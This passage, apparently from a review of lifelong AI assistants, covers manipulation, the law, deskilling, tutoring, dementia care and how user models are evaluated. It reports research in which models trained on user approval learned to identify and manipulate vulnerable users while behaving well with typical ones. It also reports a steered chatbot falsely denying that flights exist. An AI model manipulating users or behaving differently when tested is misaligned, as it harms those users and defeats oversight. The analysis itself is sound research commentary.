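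Making a system plan less far ahead prevents slow manipulation but not clickbait, which works in a single step and does its harm later, when the user stops trusting the recommendations. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored planning further ahead partly to avoid clickbait.

The last rule in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. Its appeal is that no version of the person ends up worse off than they would be without the system. But it gives a veto to every version the system could bring about, including Bob the conspiracy theorist. Joan's assistant couldn't help her stop gambling if some possible version of her would rather gamble.

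These examples are invented, so they show that each rule can fail but not how often. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the designer knows exactly how people's wants change, and the problem remains even then. Several of the rules also require knowing how the person would have been without the system. That assumption is harder to accept for a lifelong assistant, because after forty years nobody could say what Joan would have wanted if she had never had one.

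Later experiments suggest that the danger does arise in training. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models to earn approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with the rest, so testing such a model on typical users would miss the problem.

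Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, respond that designers should govern how preferences change instead of looking for the right preferences to satisfy. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, and propose limits on how far and how fast a system may shift them. They also say the person should endorse the changes on reflection. They point out that shaping preferences isn't always sinister, since schools deliberately teach fairness and doctors try to make people want to stop smoking.

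This is a more practical aim, because a company could measure how fast its users' stated goals drift. But a speed limit alone wouldn't protect Joan. A shift of one point a year on a 100-point scale is barely noticeable, but it adds up to 42 points between the ages of 25 and 67. Endorsement isn't a sufficient test either, because Alice endorses her burgers. A better check would be to ask Joan in advance which changes she would welcome. She might be glad for the assistant to make her more patient, but not to make her care less about her friends. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding such wishes about one's own future wishes to their equations, which can't directly express them.

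### Persuasion and manipulation

*Persuasion* here means giving someone reasons and leaving them to judge. *Manipulation* means changing what someone does by bypassing their judgement, through deception, pressure or the exploitation of a weakness. If the assistant shows Joan that £100 will become £700, it is persuading her. It is manipulating her if it falsely tells her that all her colleagues have already increased their contributions, or if it chooses to raise the subject on the evening of her mother's funeral because that is when she is most frightened of growing old.

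An assistant can also manipulate someone with true statements. It could push Joan to save by telling her ten true stories about pensioners with no money and none about people who died at 66 with their savings untouched.

Researchers disagree about what else manipulation requires. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), by Carroll and three others, finds that definitions depend on incentives, intent, harm and whether the influence is hidden. A definition that required human-like intention would be too narrow, because training can produce manipulative behaviour that nobody planned. If harm were required, an assistant that lied to Joan for her own good would not count as manipulative.

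A good practical test is whether the method would still work if Joan knew about it. The false claim about her colleagues would fail. Defaults often pass. George Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) found that a default for end-of-life care still influenced people who knew about it. But the test isn't perfect, because flattery can work on people who know it is flattery.

Infante and colleagues might ask whose judgement the manipulator bypasses if there is no rational agent inside Joan. The test doesn't need such an agent, because the actual Joan can learn what the assistant did and say whether she objects.

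### The user, the company and everyone else

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) argues that an assistant should respond appropriately to the competing claims of its user, its developer and society. The word "appropriately" leaves much to interpretation. Suppose Joan asks for twenty glowing reviews of her brother's restaurant, each under a different name. The assistant should refuse because the reviews would deceive diners. Since the refusal isn't for Joan's own good, it isn't paternalistic, and the assistant should tell her the real reason instead of pretending to be worried about her.

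The developer has legitimate claims too, such as not having its product used for fraud. Its claim to profit from Joan's decisions is much weaker. Suppose a laminate worktop is worth 50 points to her, net of its price, and an oak one is worth 45, but the company earns a commission worth 10 points on the oak. If the assistant gives the commission the same weight as Joan's benefit, it recommends the oak by 55 to 50. Joan loses 5 points and will probably never find out, because oak is a sensible choice. Meta's plan to take a cut of transactions made through Muse creates this kind of conflict.

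The conflict is more dangerous when a company may act on Joan's corrected preferences, meaning what she would want if she were thinking clearly. The company can then dismiss her refusals, such as her rejection of the oak, as short-sighted rather than treat them as evidence that it is wrong. Whoever estimates a person's corrected preferences therefore shouldn't profit from the answer. If profiting is unavoidable, the person's actual refusal should be final.

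Gabriel and colleagues add that a relationship with an assistant should preserve the user's autonomy and not rest on unwarranted emotional entanglement or material dependence. After thirty years, Joan could depend on her assistant simply because nobody else knows where her things are.

### What the law forbids

The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. Article 5 covers subliminal and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques, but only if they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The ban applies whether distorting behaviour is the system's objective or only its effect, so a company can't escape it just by denying intent. A separate ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social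 or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban targets serious cases. Steering Joan to a slightly worse worktop wouldn't qualify, because the harm isn't significant and, under the Act's preamble, ordinary lawful advertising isn't in itself harmful manipulation. If the assistant had been shaping Joan's tastes for decades, it would also be hard to prove what she would otherwise have decided.

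The EU's main consumer protection law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that distort consumers' decisions, even if they cause no significant harm. It also bans hidden payments for a higher place in search results. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the Commission's claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their clear consent and made it hard to cancel.

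The law requires a trustee to put the beneficiary first, but none of these rules requires an assistant to put its user first. An assistant can comply with all of them and still favour its maker whenever two options are nearly equal. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How can (A)I help?* warns more generally that regulation may not be equipped to deal with the risks of assistants.

### Are assistants weakening people's judgement?

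The right to decide for oneself is less useful to someone who has lost the ability to do so. *Intelligent Cognitive Assistants* lists as one challenge improving what people can do with an assistant without reducing what they can do alone. One participant, the sociologist Janet Vertesi, also worried that assistants that decide too much about what people will like could lock them into a single point of view.

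The clearest evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect growths. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain some of the drop, but it is large enough to worry a pharmacist who lets an assistant check her doses.

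Evidence about everyday judgement is weaker. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about its output, while those with more confidence in themselves reported thinking more critically. People may sensibly check less when the AI is reliable, and a survey can't show whether their ability declined.

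In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases where the assistant might distort someone's beliefs, make value judgements for them, or script their actions. Severe cases made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. At a rate of one in 2,000, somebody who had five conversations a day would have about one severe case a year, if the risk were evenly spread. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for these effects, so training on users' approval could make the problem worse. The researchers could see only the conversations, and mostly couldn't tell what people did afterwards.

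An assistant's memory can make it more likely to decide for users. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested models on twenty choices that depend on the user's own priorities, such as whether to take a train or a plane with two young children. With neutral memories, the models almost never made the choice for the user. With a stored preference for short answers, they named an option without explaining the trade-off in 3% to 38% of answers, depending on the model. When the researchers planted a preference in the memory, the rate reached 95% for DeepSeek's model and 80% for a small Gemini model. Users who ask for short answers haven't asked the assistant to set their priorities, and they may not realise that it chose for them because of a note saved months ago.

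The test measured the models' answers, not whether anyone's judgement got worse. Part of the problem seems fixable. In one of the test's conditions, answering in two stages reduced the rate from 60% to 15% for DeepSeek's model and from 40% to zero for Claude Haiku. Joan's assistant could tell her, in an equally short answer, that the train is greener, the plane is quicker, and the choice depends on which she cares about more.

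## Childhood, working life and old age

As an adult, Joan can often tell when her assistant is wrong, so she can overrule it. Her granddaughter Rosa, who is nine and learning fractions, usually can't, and one day Joan may not be able to either. The most useful things to model also change with age: the skills Rosa has learned, Joan's shifting goals in mid-career, and the things Joan can still do alone in her eighties.

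### Childhood: what a child is ready to learn

*Bayesian knowledge tracing*, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in 1994, uses a pupil's right and wrong answers to estimate whether she has learned a skill. The standard version, as the survey *Knowledge Tracing* (2022) describes it, treats a skill as either learned or not learned. It has four parameters:

- P(L₀) is the probability that the pupil already knew the skill at the start.
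- P(T) is the probability that she learns it from each practice question.
- P(G) is the probability that she guesses correctly without knowing it.
- P(S) is the probability that she slips and gets it wrong despite knowing it.

Suppose these are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 for adding fractions. If Rosa gets the first question right, either she knew how to do it and didn't slip (0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36) or she didn't know and guessed (0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12). By Bayes' rule, the probability that she knew is 0.36 ÷ 0.48, or 0.75. She may also have learned from the question, so the system adds 20% of the remaining 0.25, which gives 0.80. If she gets it wrong, the same steps give 0.26.

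The standard version assumes that pupils never forget, which makes it unreliable after the summer holidays. *StanBKT* (2026), a recent program for fitting such models, includes a forgetting rate. It also caps the probabilities of guessing and slipping at 0.5, because a higher slip rate would imply that pupils who understand fractions usually get them wrong.

The psychologist Lev Vygotsky thought that a child's unaided performance was only part of what a teacher needed to know. His *zone of proximal development* is the range of tasks that a learner can do with help but not alone. The 2016 workshop called for assistants that keep estimating something similar. Standard knowledge tracing can't do this because it ignores help. If Rosa can't do either task alone, but can add thirds and quarters after one hint and still can't divide fractions after five, the addition is in her zone and the division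 isn't yet.

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutor that takes account of how students use help. The students were learning Python programming and rarely solved a problem at the first attempt, often because of small punctuation errors. Ordinary knowledge tracing would have estimated that they never learned anything. The tutor instead estimates each student's starting level, ceiling and learning speed. A language model assesses how many serious attempts a problem took and whether the student asked the chatbot for explanations or just for the answer. The tutor updates its estimates with a particle filter, the method used to infer forgetfulness in the T-maze, and chooses the next problem from four levels of difficulty.

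In the trial, 770 students at ten high schools in Taipei took a five-month Python course with the same lessons and chatbot. The system chose problems for a random half of the students, while the rest got a fixed sequence from easy to hard. On a written exam without devices, the first group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 56th. The advantage was 0.22 standard deviations for beginners and almost zero for students who already knew some Python. Chung and colleagues equate the average advantage to as much as six to nine months of schooling, but this assumes that students gain 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations in a school year, which may not apply to a first course in Python.

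This is good evidence for modelling the learner, because the two groups differed only in the problems they got. But the system also chose harder problems on average, which might have helped even without personalisation. Chung and colleagues argue against this using a pilot with 28 students, which is too few to rule it out. They think the main cause was engagement, since students with personalised problems spent longer on about the same number of problems.

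Tutoring can also work without much of a user model. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi, reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in which human tutors checked every message the AI drafted. Pupils who had worked with the AI got the first question on the next topic right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those who had worked with a human tutor alone, though the difference could be due to chance. The AI had no record of earlier sessions. Tutors most often changed its messages to adjust the pacing, because pupils lost patience with its questions. Modelling pupils' frustration might therefore have helped the AI more than modelling their understanding of maths better.

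The tutor also has to avoid doing the student's work. The review *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes a high-school experiment in which an unrestricted chatbot reduced learning, while a version that gave hints largely avoided the loss. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that gains lasted for undergraduates who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. But the students chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

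### Who controls a child's record

By the time Rosa is 18, her AI tutor could have a record of nine years of her mistakes. Nobody will mind that she once struggled with fractions, but a note that she gives up easily could still affect what the tutor offers her. If it gives her only easy problems, she has no chance to show that she can persist with hard ones.

Rosa, her parents, her school and the company all have some claim on this record, so it is more useful to ask who can read, correct and delete it than who owns it. Rosa's parents agreed to it on her behalf and for her benefit, so their control should shrink as she becomes able to decide for herself. Medicine works roughly like this. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) notes that respect for autonomy is the key principle for older adolescents who have the capacity to decide, as it is for adults.

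EU data protection law gives people a right to have online services erase data collected from them as children, even after they grow up. The main American law on children's online privacy instead gives parents of under-13s the right to have data deleted.

At 18, Rosa should be able to erase the record without having to justify it, because she never agreed to the record. It may show which explanations worked for her dyslexia, and she may not know what she will later need, but she can keep a copy. Erasing the record should also remove whatever the system inferred from it. Otherwise, an inference such as "gives up easily" could remain after the answers behind it were deleted. Her right doesn't extend to all information about her. Joan's assistant also has notes on Rosa's visits and nut allergy, which are part of Joan's life too.

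### Working life: when many goals change at once

Joan's son was born when she was 30. Within a month, her assistant's notes on her sleep, spending, evenings and ambitions were all doubtful. She still wanted to become head of the pharmacy, but this now competed with wanting to be at home. Some changes were temporary. She answered emails at four in the morning for three months, and an assistant that treated this as a lasting habit would have offered her very early meetings for years.

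*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people's preferences change after an event. Over 13 weeks, 160 people described new experiences they had planned, rated six preferences that each one might affect, and rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of this may be ordinary fluctuation, and most planned experiences are much milder than having a baby. But if the figure is roughly right, an assistant that discarded its notes after every event would usually be wrong to do so. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) found in records of real online engagement that 77% of sustained interests were reinforced over time, while 13% faded and 8% were new.

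Li and colleagues then tested whether language models notice a change that the user hasn't spelled out. They simulated 360 users with six months of conversations each. One user enjoys philosophical discussion in the style of Socrates, but prefers direct advice after she becomes a chief executive. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the model has to choose the answer that suits her now from five options. One of the other options suits her old preference.

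The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time, and ten did worse than random guessing. Scores could fall below chance because the researchers kept only questions that a panel of five models, including some of the 25, had got wrong without seeing the history. When they were wrong, all 25 models chose the outdated answer more often than chance, but the effect was fairly small. On average, 29% of wrong answers were the outdated one, compared with the 25% expected from random errors. The models were also bad at preferences that hadn't changed.

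Results from two newer models give clearer evidence about the cause. On 200 questions about changed preferences, GPT-6 Astra scored 27% and Gemini 4 Argon 58% even when they were given only the relevant conversations, so their errors didn't come from failing to find those conversations. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised the scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively.

This suggests that Joan's assistant should ask her whether her preferences have changed. A real chief executive may still enjoy Socrates, and a model that always inferred the simulated change would often be wrong about real people. A keyword search through the history found the conversation about the life event slightly less often than a random selection did, because a conversation about a promotion doesn't mention how someone likes to talk about philosophy. The result suggests that the assistant should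 mark related notes as doubtful as soon as Joan mentions a birth, a diagnosis or a new job, rather than wait until it needs a preference and then search for reasons to doubt it.

After a loss, an assistant should stop related content first and ask later. *Pregnancy loss and unethical algorithms* (Golpayegani, 2021) describes advertising systems that could identify a pregnancy from a few searches but kept targeting women after a miscarriage, even when the women had searched for miscarriage symptoms and joined support groups. Pausing baby advertisements by mistake does very little harm to a woman who is still pregnant, while continuing them after a miscarriage can be cruel.

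No field study seems to have followed an assistant's users through a birth, a new job or a bereavement, so it is unclear how well current products handle these events.

### Old age: prompts and reminders

People with dementia can lose track of a task while doing it, so a reminder to start isn't enough. In *The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing*, Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues (2008) tested a system that uses a camera to follow someone washing their hands. It estimates which of five steps the person has reached and how aware and responsive they are. It then chooses whether to wait, give a simple prompt, give a more specific one such as "try turning the silver knobs", add a video, or call a caregiver.

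Six people in a Toronto care home washed their hands once each weekday for eight weeks, with COACH in use for half of the time. Those with moderate dementia completed 11% more steps without a caregiver and needed 60% fewer interactions with one when COACH was in use. About a fifth of COACH's actions were not clinically correct, which would matter more if someone were using a stove. Scores on a standard cognitive test didn't reliably predict how well people did, so an assistant can't set its level of help from a diagnosis alone. The review *Quantitative Research on Digitalized Treatment Options for Older Adults With Mental Illness* describes small studies in which much simpler technology, a light beam and a Walkman, was enough to prompt people through making breakfast or coffee.

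Larger trials have been less encouraging. *Effects of the Digital App “Support, Monitoring and Reminder Technology”* (Ghani, Thant and colleagues, 2026) reports an 18-month trial with 1,078 people who had *mild cognitive impairment*, a decline in memory or thinking that leaves most daily activities intact. Half received a tablet with reminders about medication and appointments. Their quality of life was 0.75 points better on a scale from 13 to 52, but they didn't take their medication significantly more reliably, and their cognition was no better. About 40% of participants dropped out. Participants had to be able to manage their own medication to join, so the reminders may have had little to improve. *Stakeholder’s experiences of living and caring in technology-rich supported living environments* reports that in ATTILA, another randomised trial, assistive technology didn't necessarily keep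 people with dementia in their own homes for longer.

People may get more from help with goals they chose. In *Feasibility of a Co-Designed Personalized Cognitive Reablement Program* (Yiannis, Macpherson and colleagues, 2026), a psychologist helped 15 people with early dementia or mild impairment pick two or three goals, such as remembering household chores or writing their life story. A voice assistant then supported these goals for 12 weeks. Nine of the 15 reported meeting or exceeding their goals, but the comparison group didn't set any, so some might have succeeded without the assistant. Participants rated it only 56 out of 100 for ease of use.

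### Noticing decline

When Joan is 82, her assistant can compare her with herself at 72, while a doctor meeting her for the first time has to compare her with other people her age. The assistant might notice that she has started repeating questions, typing more slowly or taking her tablets late. *Clinical Outcomes of Passive Sensors in Remote Monitoring*, a review, reports that people with mild impairment had more interrupted sleep and missed medication more often. But grief, arthritis or a new prescription could cause some of the same changes.

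The studies closest to what an assistant could do are small. *Cog-TiPRO* (2025) describes a method for detecting cognitive decline from 18 months of voice commands by 15 older adults. Shen, Benge and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Smartphone Sensing Reveals Gait and Typing Biomarkers of Cognitive Impairment*, analyzed phone data from 21 people. *Conversational AI for Perceived Cognitive Decline Screening in Older Adults* (2026) looks for signs of perceived decline in chatbot interviews and explicitly doesn't treat the chatbot as a clinical detector.

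The assistant's own help can also hide a decline. If it reminds Joan of every appointment, she won't miss any, however bad her memory becomes. To notice the decline, it would have to track how many reminders she needs.

False alarms are hard to avoid because the assistant would check so often. Suppose 20 in 1,000 people of Joan's age start to decline in a given year, and the assistant catches 16 of them. If each monthly check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 111 of the other 980 people will have at least one during the year. Only about one in eight of the people flagged would be declining.

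A false alarm could frighten Joan and make her doubt a memory that is working normally. If her son also got the alert, he might take over her bank account or press her to stop driving. So the assistant should tell Joan first, and describe what it observed instead of suggesting a diagnosis. If it says "You've asked me for the dentist's number four times this week", she can explain that she kept losing the piece of paper she wrote it on. While she is well, she should also decide whom the assistant may tell if she can no longer judge the evidence herself.

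If the decline is real, the assistant can apply COACH's graded approach to other tasks. When Joan stops halfway through making tea, it can wait, then ask what comes next, then mention the kettle, and call someone only if none of this works. It should decide how much to help with each task separately, because she may lose track of her bills but still bake well. If it took over the baking, she would lose practice and something she enjoys. It should also sometimes help less, in case she only had a bad month. It should step in sooner with medication or gas, because a failed attempt could injure her.

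### Should earlier wishes govern?

Dementia can also change what someone seems to want. Suppose Joan told her assistant at 60 that she didn't want her former colleagues to see her if she ever got dementia. At 84 she has dementia, and is delighted whenever one of them visits.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin and the law professor Rebecca Dresser disagree about such conflicts. Their main example is Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed very happy. *Advance directives as a tool to respect patients’ values and preferences* recounts how Dworkin imagined that Margo, while fully competent, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness if she developed Alzheimer's. The question is whether doctors should let her die if she then gets pneumonia.

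Dworkin thought her earlier decision should govern. *Eudaimonia and well-being* explains his distinction between *experiential interests*, such as enjoying a meal, and *critical interests*, which concern what gives a whole life its shape and meaning. On his view, Margo still has critical interests after she loses the ability to think about them. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* explains why, on this view, following her directive is better for her as well as respecting her autonomy. Critical interests matter more to how well a life goes, and only the competent Margo could judge hers.

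Dresser argues that doctors should act on the patient's present interests. Dignity and privacy matter a great deal to most competent adults, but someone with severe dementia may no longer be able to care about them. Letting Margo die would then deprive her of a life she enjoys for the sake of values that no longer affect her.

Dworkin is right that something can be bad for a person who doesn't notice it. Most people would think they had been wronged if a friend secretly betrayed them. But his argument is weaker if Margo misjudged what dementia would be like, and few healthy people know that they couldn't be happy with it. The later Margo has experienced dementia, but that doesn't necessarily mean she knows better, because she can't compare her present life with the values behind her directive in the way that Joan, at 52, could weigh her old ambition against a shorter working week.

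A more radical objection, which *Navigating Dementia and Delirium* traces to Derek Parfit, is that dementia may leave so little psychological continuity that the patient is no longer the person who signed the directive. The directive would then be one person's instruction about somebody else. But the same reasoning would make it hard to explain why Joan's savings should pay for her care.

For most of an assistant's decisions, Dresser's view seems safer. Turning away Joan's visitors would deprive her of a weekly pleasure to protect an image she no longer thinks about. The assistant should tell her son about the old instruction and how she reacts to the visits, and leave the decision to him. It certainly shouldn't decide whether to treat pneumonia. Dworkin's argument also concerns a considered, formal directive, and little of a lifelong record is considered or formal. If Joan said at 43, after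 a sad film, that she would rather be dead than in a nursing home, she wasn't giving medical instructions.

### Predicting what a patient would want

Many people never write an advance directive, so relatives have to guess what treatment they would want. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed predicting a patient's wishes from surveys of similar people. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes training a language model on the patient's own emails, medical records and other writing. The model would predict which treatment the patient would choose, how strongly they would feel about it, and how much they would want their family involved. A lifelong assistant would have far more of this material than anyone else.

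The argument for a predictor is partly that relatives are poor at predicting what a patient would want. According to Earp and colleagues, they do only slightly better than chance in studies where it is medically unclear which treatment is best, and many find the responsibility very distressing. The predictor could advise relatives without replacing them. Earp and colleagues knew of no one who had built one when they wrote.

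One objection is that some people wouldn't want an algorithm to work out their wishes, even correctly. Earp and colleagues reply that its use should be voluntary wherever possible, and that people should be able to exclude material such as old social media posts. So if Rosa had erased her childhood record, no predictor should try to reconstruct it. Earp and colleagues find it harder to explain how anyone could check a prediction, since the patient can no longer confirm it. Researchers can test a predictor on hypothetical choices that people make while well, but people may choose differently once they are ill.

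In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that if Joan wrote about the decision, her family should read what she wrote. If she didn't, the model will fill the gap with patterns from other people, in a voice that sounds like hers. Marchegiani proposes a system that finds her relevant statements and shows them word for word, with their dates and context.

This overlooks that many weak clues could together be informative. Suppose Joan made five remarks that are each 1.5 times as probable if she would refuse a treatment as if she would accept it. Starting from an even chance, Bayes' rule gives an 88% probability that she would refuse. But if she made all five in the week after a friend's funeral, they may be little more informative than one, which would give about 60%. Her family could notice this only if they saw the dates of the remarks as well as the prediction.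 So even a useful predictor should come with the evidence that Marchegiani wants to show. The predictor should also exclude emails that the assistant drafted for Joan, because it may otherwise treat the assistant's words as hers.

Even a perfect prediction of what the competent Joan would have chosen wouldn't settle the dispute between Dworkin and Dresser, because Dresser denies that this choice should decide the matter. Joan could help by writing a directive while she is well, which Marchegiani also considers the best option. At 67 she could tell her assistant what treatment she would want, and whether her family should still follow those instructions if she later seems happy with a life she now dreads.

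## How user models are tested

Suppose Joan's assistant concludes that she wants to see more of her sister, and starts suggesting times to phone. The conclusion may be wrong. It may also be right but useless, because Joan would have phoned anyway. Or the suggestions may work and still leave her worse off, because the calls take up evenings she would have spent with friends, whom she needed more. So researchers have to ask separately whether a user model is accurate, whether it improves the help, and whether the help improves the person's life. Most have studied accuracy, which they can measure in a week.

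### Asking people whether the model is right

The simplest test is to show people what the system has inferred about them and ask whether it is true. The accuracy ratings of 75% to 80% for the General User Model and Tempo came from this kind of test. It checks inferences about real lives, and the person is usually the best available source on their own life. But the Barnum effect, people's tendency to accept generic descriptions as accurate portraits of themselves, can inflate the ratings. The psychologist Bertram Forer demonstrated the effect in 1948 by giving all his students the same text, which each of them took to be a personal profile. They rated its accuracy at 4.3 out of 5 on average.

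A good control would be to mix in statements about someone else. Suppose Joan rates 40 statements without knowing that 20 of them describe another hospital pharmacist. If she accepts 16 of her own and 12 of the other pharmacist's, the system's accuracy is 80%, but only 20 points of that reflect information specific to Joan. The gap would be wider with a random adult's profile, because the system would also get credit for identifying that she works in a hospital. The two sets should be equally flattering, and the other pharmacist has to agree to let a colleague read the statements about them.

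This control doesn't help when Joan is wrong about herself. If she thinks her estimates for building work are accurate, she will reject a correct statement that they are too short, so researchers need invoices as well as ratings.

*Experience sampling* reduces the errors that arise because people remember their days badly. A phone asks them at random moments what they are doing, what they are trying to do or how they feel, and researchers compare the answers with what the system inferred at the time. But people skip more prompts when they are busy. If Joan is busy half the time, and answers 30% of the prompts when busy and 90% when free, she will appear to be busy only 25% of the time. The questions also interrupt her, and being asked five times a day what she is trying to achieve may change what she does.

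### JARVIS-Bench

Researchers can avoid ratings altogether if the system has to predict answers that the person has already given. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Personal Intelligence Agents on Long-Horizon Real-User Daily Traces*, did this for a benchmark called JARVIS-Bench. For 28 to 44 days, 42 people logged their meals, work, exercise, shopping and other activities in a phone app. They also answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. Language models then attempted four tasks:

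- *Implicit preferences*: choosing the person's answer to each survey question from four options.
- *Proactive help*: picking out the moments when the person had said that help would be welcome.
- *Emotion*: predicting how the person felt during an event.
- *Cross-domain transfer*: answering the survey questions with one area of life removed from the log, or with only one area left in.

The first task tested models with five levels of user memory: none, the first 14 days of the log, the whole log, the log plus a written profile, and all of that plus hints distilled from the survey. The average accuracy of 54 models was 34.8% with no memory, 47.2% with the whole log and about 51% with the profile added. The best score from the log alone was 55.0%. GPT-6 Astra reached 73.2% when it also had the profile and hints.

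The 34.8% is a baseline, like the stranger's profile. Random guessing would score 25%, so general knowledge of what people tend to prefer added nearly 10 points. Information from five or six weeks of a person's life added only about 12 more.

Even those 12 points are probably an overestimate. About half of the events in each log are synthetic, and a language model wrote many of them to express preferences from the person's survey. When Zhang and colleagues tested four models without the synthetic events, accuracy from the log fell by 2 to 11 points. They also had people check their own synthetic events and excluded eight whose events failed, so those who remained may be unusually easy to imitate.

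On the other tasks, the scores look worse beside a simple baseline. People had wanted help at 111 of 254 moments, so a program that always offered it would have had an F1 of 0.61. Four of the ten models tested scored lower than that when given text descriptions of the events, and the best scored 0.71. In the emotion task, 78 of 123 events were positive, so always answering "positive" would have been right 63% of the time. The best model was right 70% of the time. In the transfer task, removing leisure events lowered three GPT-5 models' scores on questions about leisure by about 13 points. This drop measures how much leisure events help predict someone's taste in leisure, so it doesn't show whether they help predict how that person likes to work.

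Zhang and colleagues give no human score for comparison because a stranger can't know someone's preferences better than that person does. A score from Joan's sister would still show whether 55% is poor or about as good as anyone gets. Asking Joan the same questions a month later would also help. If she repeated only 85% of her answers, no user model could be expected to reach 100%.

### Reading a language model's internal picture of its user

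None of these tests shows what a language model represents about Joan but doesn't write down. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for such representations of users with probes, small programs that predict something from a model's activations. They had language models role-play users of different ages, genders, education levels and social classes. Probes trained on one version of Llama 2 identified these attributes in new role-played conversations with 94% to 98% accuracy.

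The researchers displayed the results beside the chat and let people change them. In a study with 19 people, the display was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time after six turns. Averaged over all turns, it was right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). In one test, the chatbot offered direct flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers set the user's social class to low, it claimed there weren't any.

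Two years later, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, showed that the probes' high accuracy is weak evidence of a user model. Garg trained a simple program on the words and letter sequences in the same conversations, without using any language model's activations:

| Attribute | Chen and colleagues' probes | Wording alone |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% |
| Education | 96% | 97% |
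| Social class | 97% | 96% |

The role-played users had made their attributes obvious, so anything that preserved their words would have allowed good predictions. Part of what the simple program learned was the style of the language model that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained the program on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%. Garg points out that Llama may still have a user model, but the accuracy figures can't establish that it does.

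The Hawaii example is better evidence, because changing the activations changed the answer. It still leaves some doubt, because pushing the activations towards "low income" might just make the chatbot write more about cheap things, regardless of how it models the user.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, addressed more of these problems. They had a language model read a real conversation and answer multiple-choice questions about the user. They then compressed its activations into 128 numbers, inserted these into a copy of the model that hadn't seen the conversation, and trained the compression until the copy gave similar answers. The 128 numbers therefore have to contain what the model would say about this user, in a form the model can use.

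In a small Llama model, editing the numbers flipped 78% of the answers it was meant to flip, compared with 21% for the usual way of steering activations and 13% for random changes. But the edits also flipped 37% of the answers about other attributes, so correcting the model's estimate of Joan's age might change its estimate of her education. Holmov and colleagues also found that probes trained on messages with an explicit cue about the user scored 0.99 on similar messages but 0.43 on natural conversations, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their own method scored 0.67. They also describe an approach by Choi and colleagues in which a second language model translates activations into ordinary sentences about the user.

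Holmov and colleagues measured how the model represents its user, and that representation may be false. Their method could reveal whether an assistant still treats Joan as a pharmacist after she has deleted the note saying she is one, but not whether the assistant is right about her or whether being right would improve its help. The method requires access to the model's activations, which for most commercial assistants only the company has.

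### Testing the help

In a *Wizard-of-Oz* study, a hidden person plays the system, as Microsoft's experts did for Excel users in the Lumière project. This can show whether people would want a kind of help before anyone builds it. The hidden person can also make deliberate mistakes, such as interrupting at the wrong moment one time in five, to find out how many errors people will tolerate. The method can't show that a machine could do the job. It is also impractical for long studies, since nobody can operate Joan's calendar by hand for a year.

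Once a system exists, a *micro-randomised trial* can test its individual prompts. An ordinary trial randomises each person once, to have the assistant or not. A micro-randomised trial randomises every prompt, so each person is in both groups many times over. Suppose Joan's assistant flips a coin at four o'clock each working day to decide whether to suggest a walk. After 60 days, the results might look like this:

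| | Suggestion | No suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Days with long meetings | Walked on 10 of 15 | Walked on 3 of 15 |
| Other days | Walked on 5 of 15 | Walked on 6 of 15 |
| All days | Walked on 15 of 30 | Walked on 9 of 30 |

The suggestion seems to raise Joan's chance of walking from 30% to 50%, and seems to work only after long meetings. The evidence from Joan alone is weak, because the 95% margin of error on the 20-point difference is about 24 points. With 100 people like her, the margin would be about 2 points.

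A coin flip can also test the user model. It could determine whether a suggestion appears at four o'clock or at the time the model rates best, with the same suggestion either way. That would isolate the effect of timing, which the studies of proactive programming assistants couldn't do.

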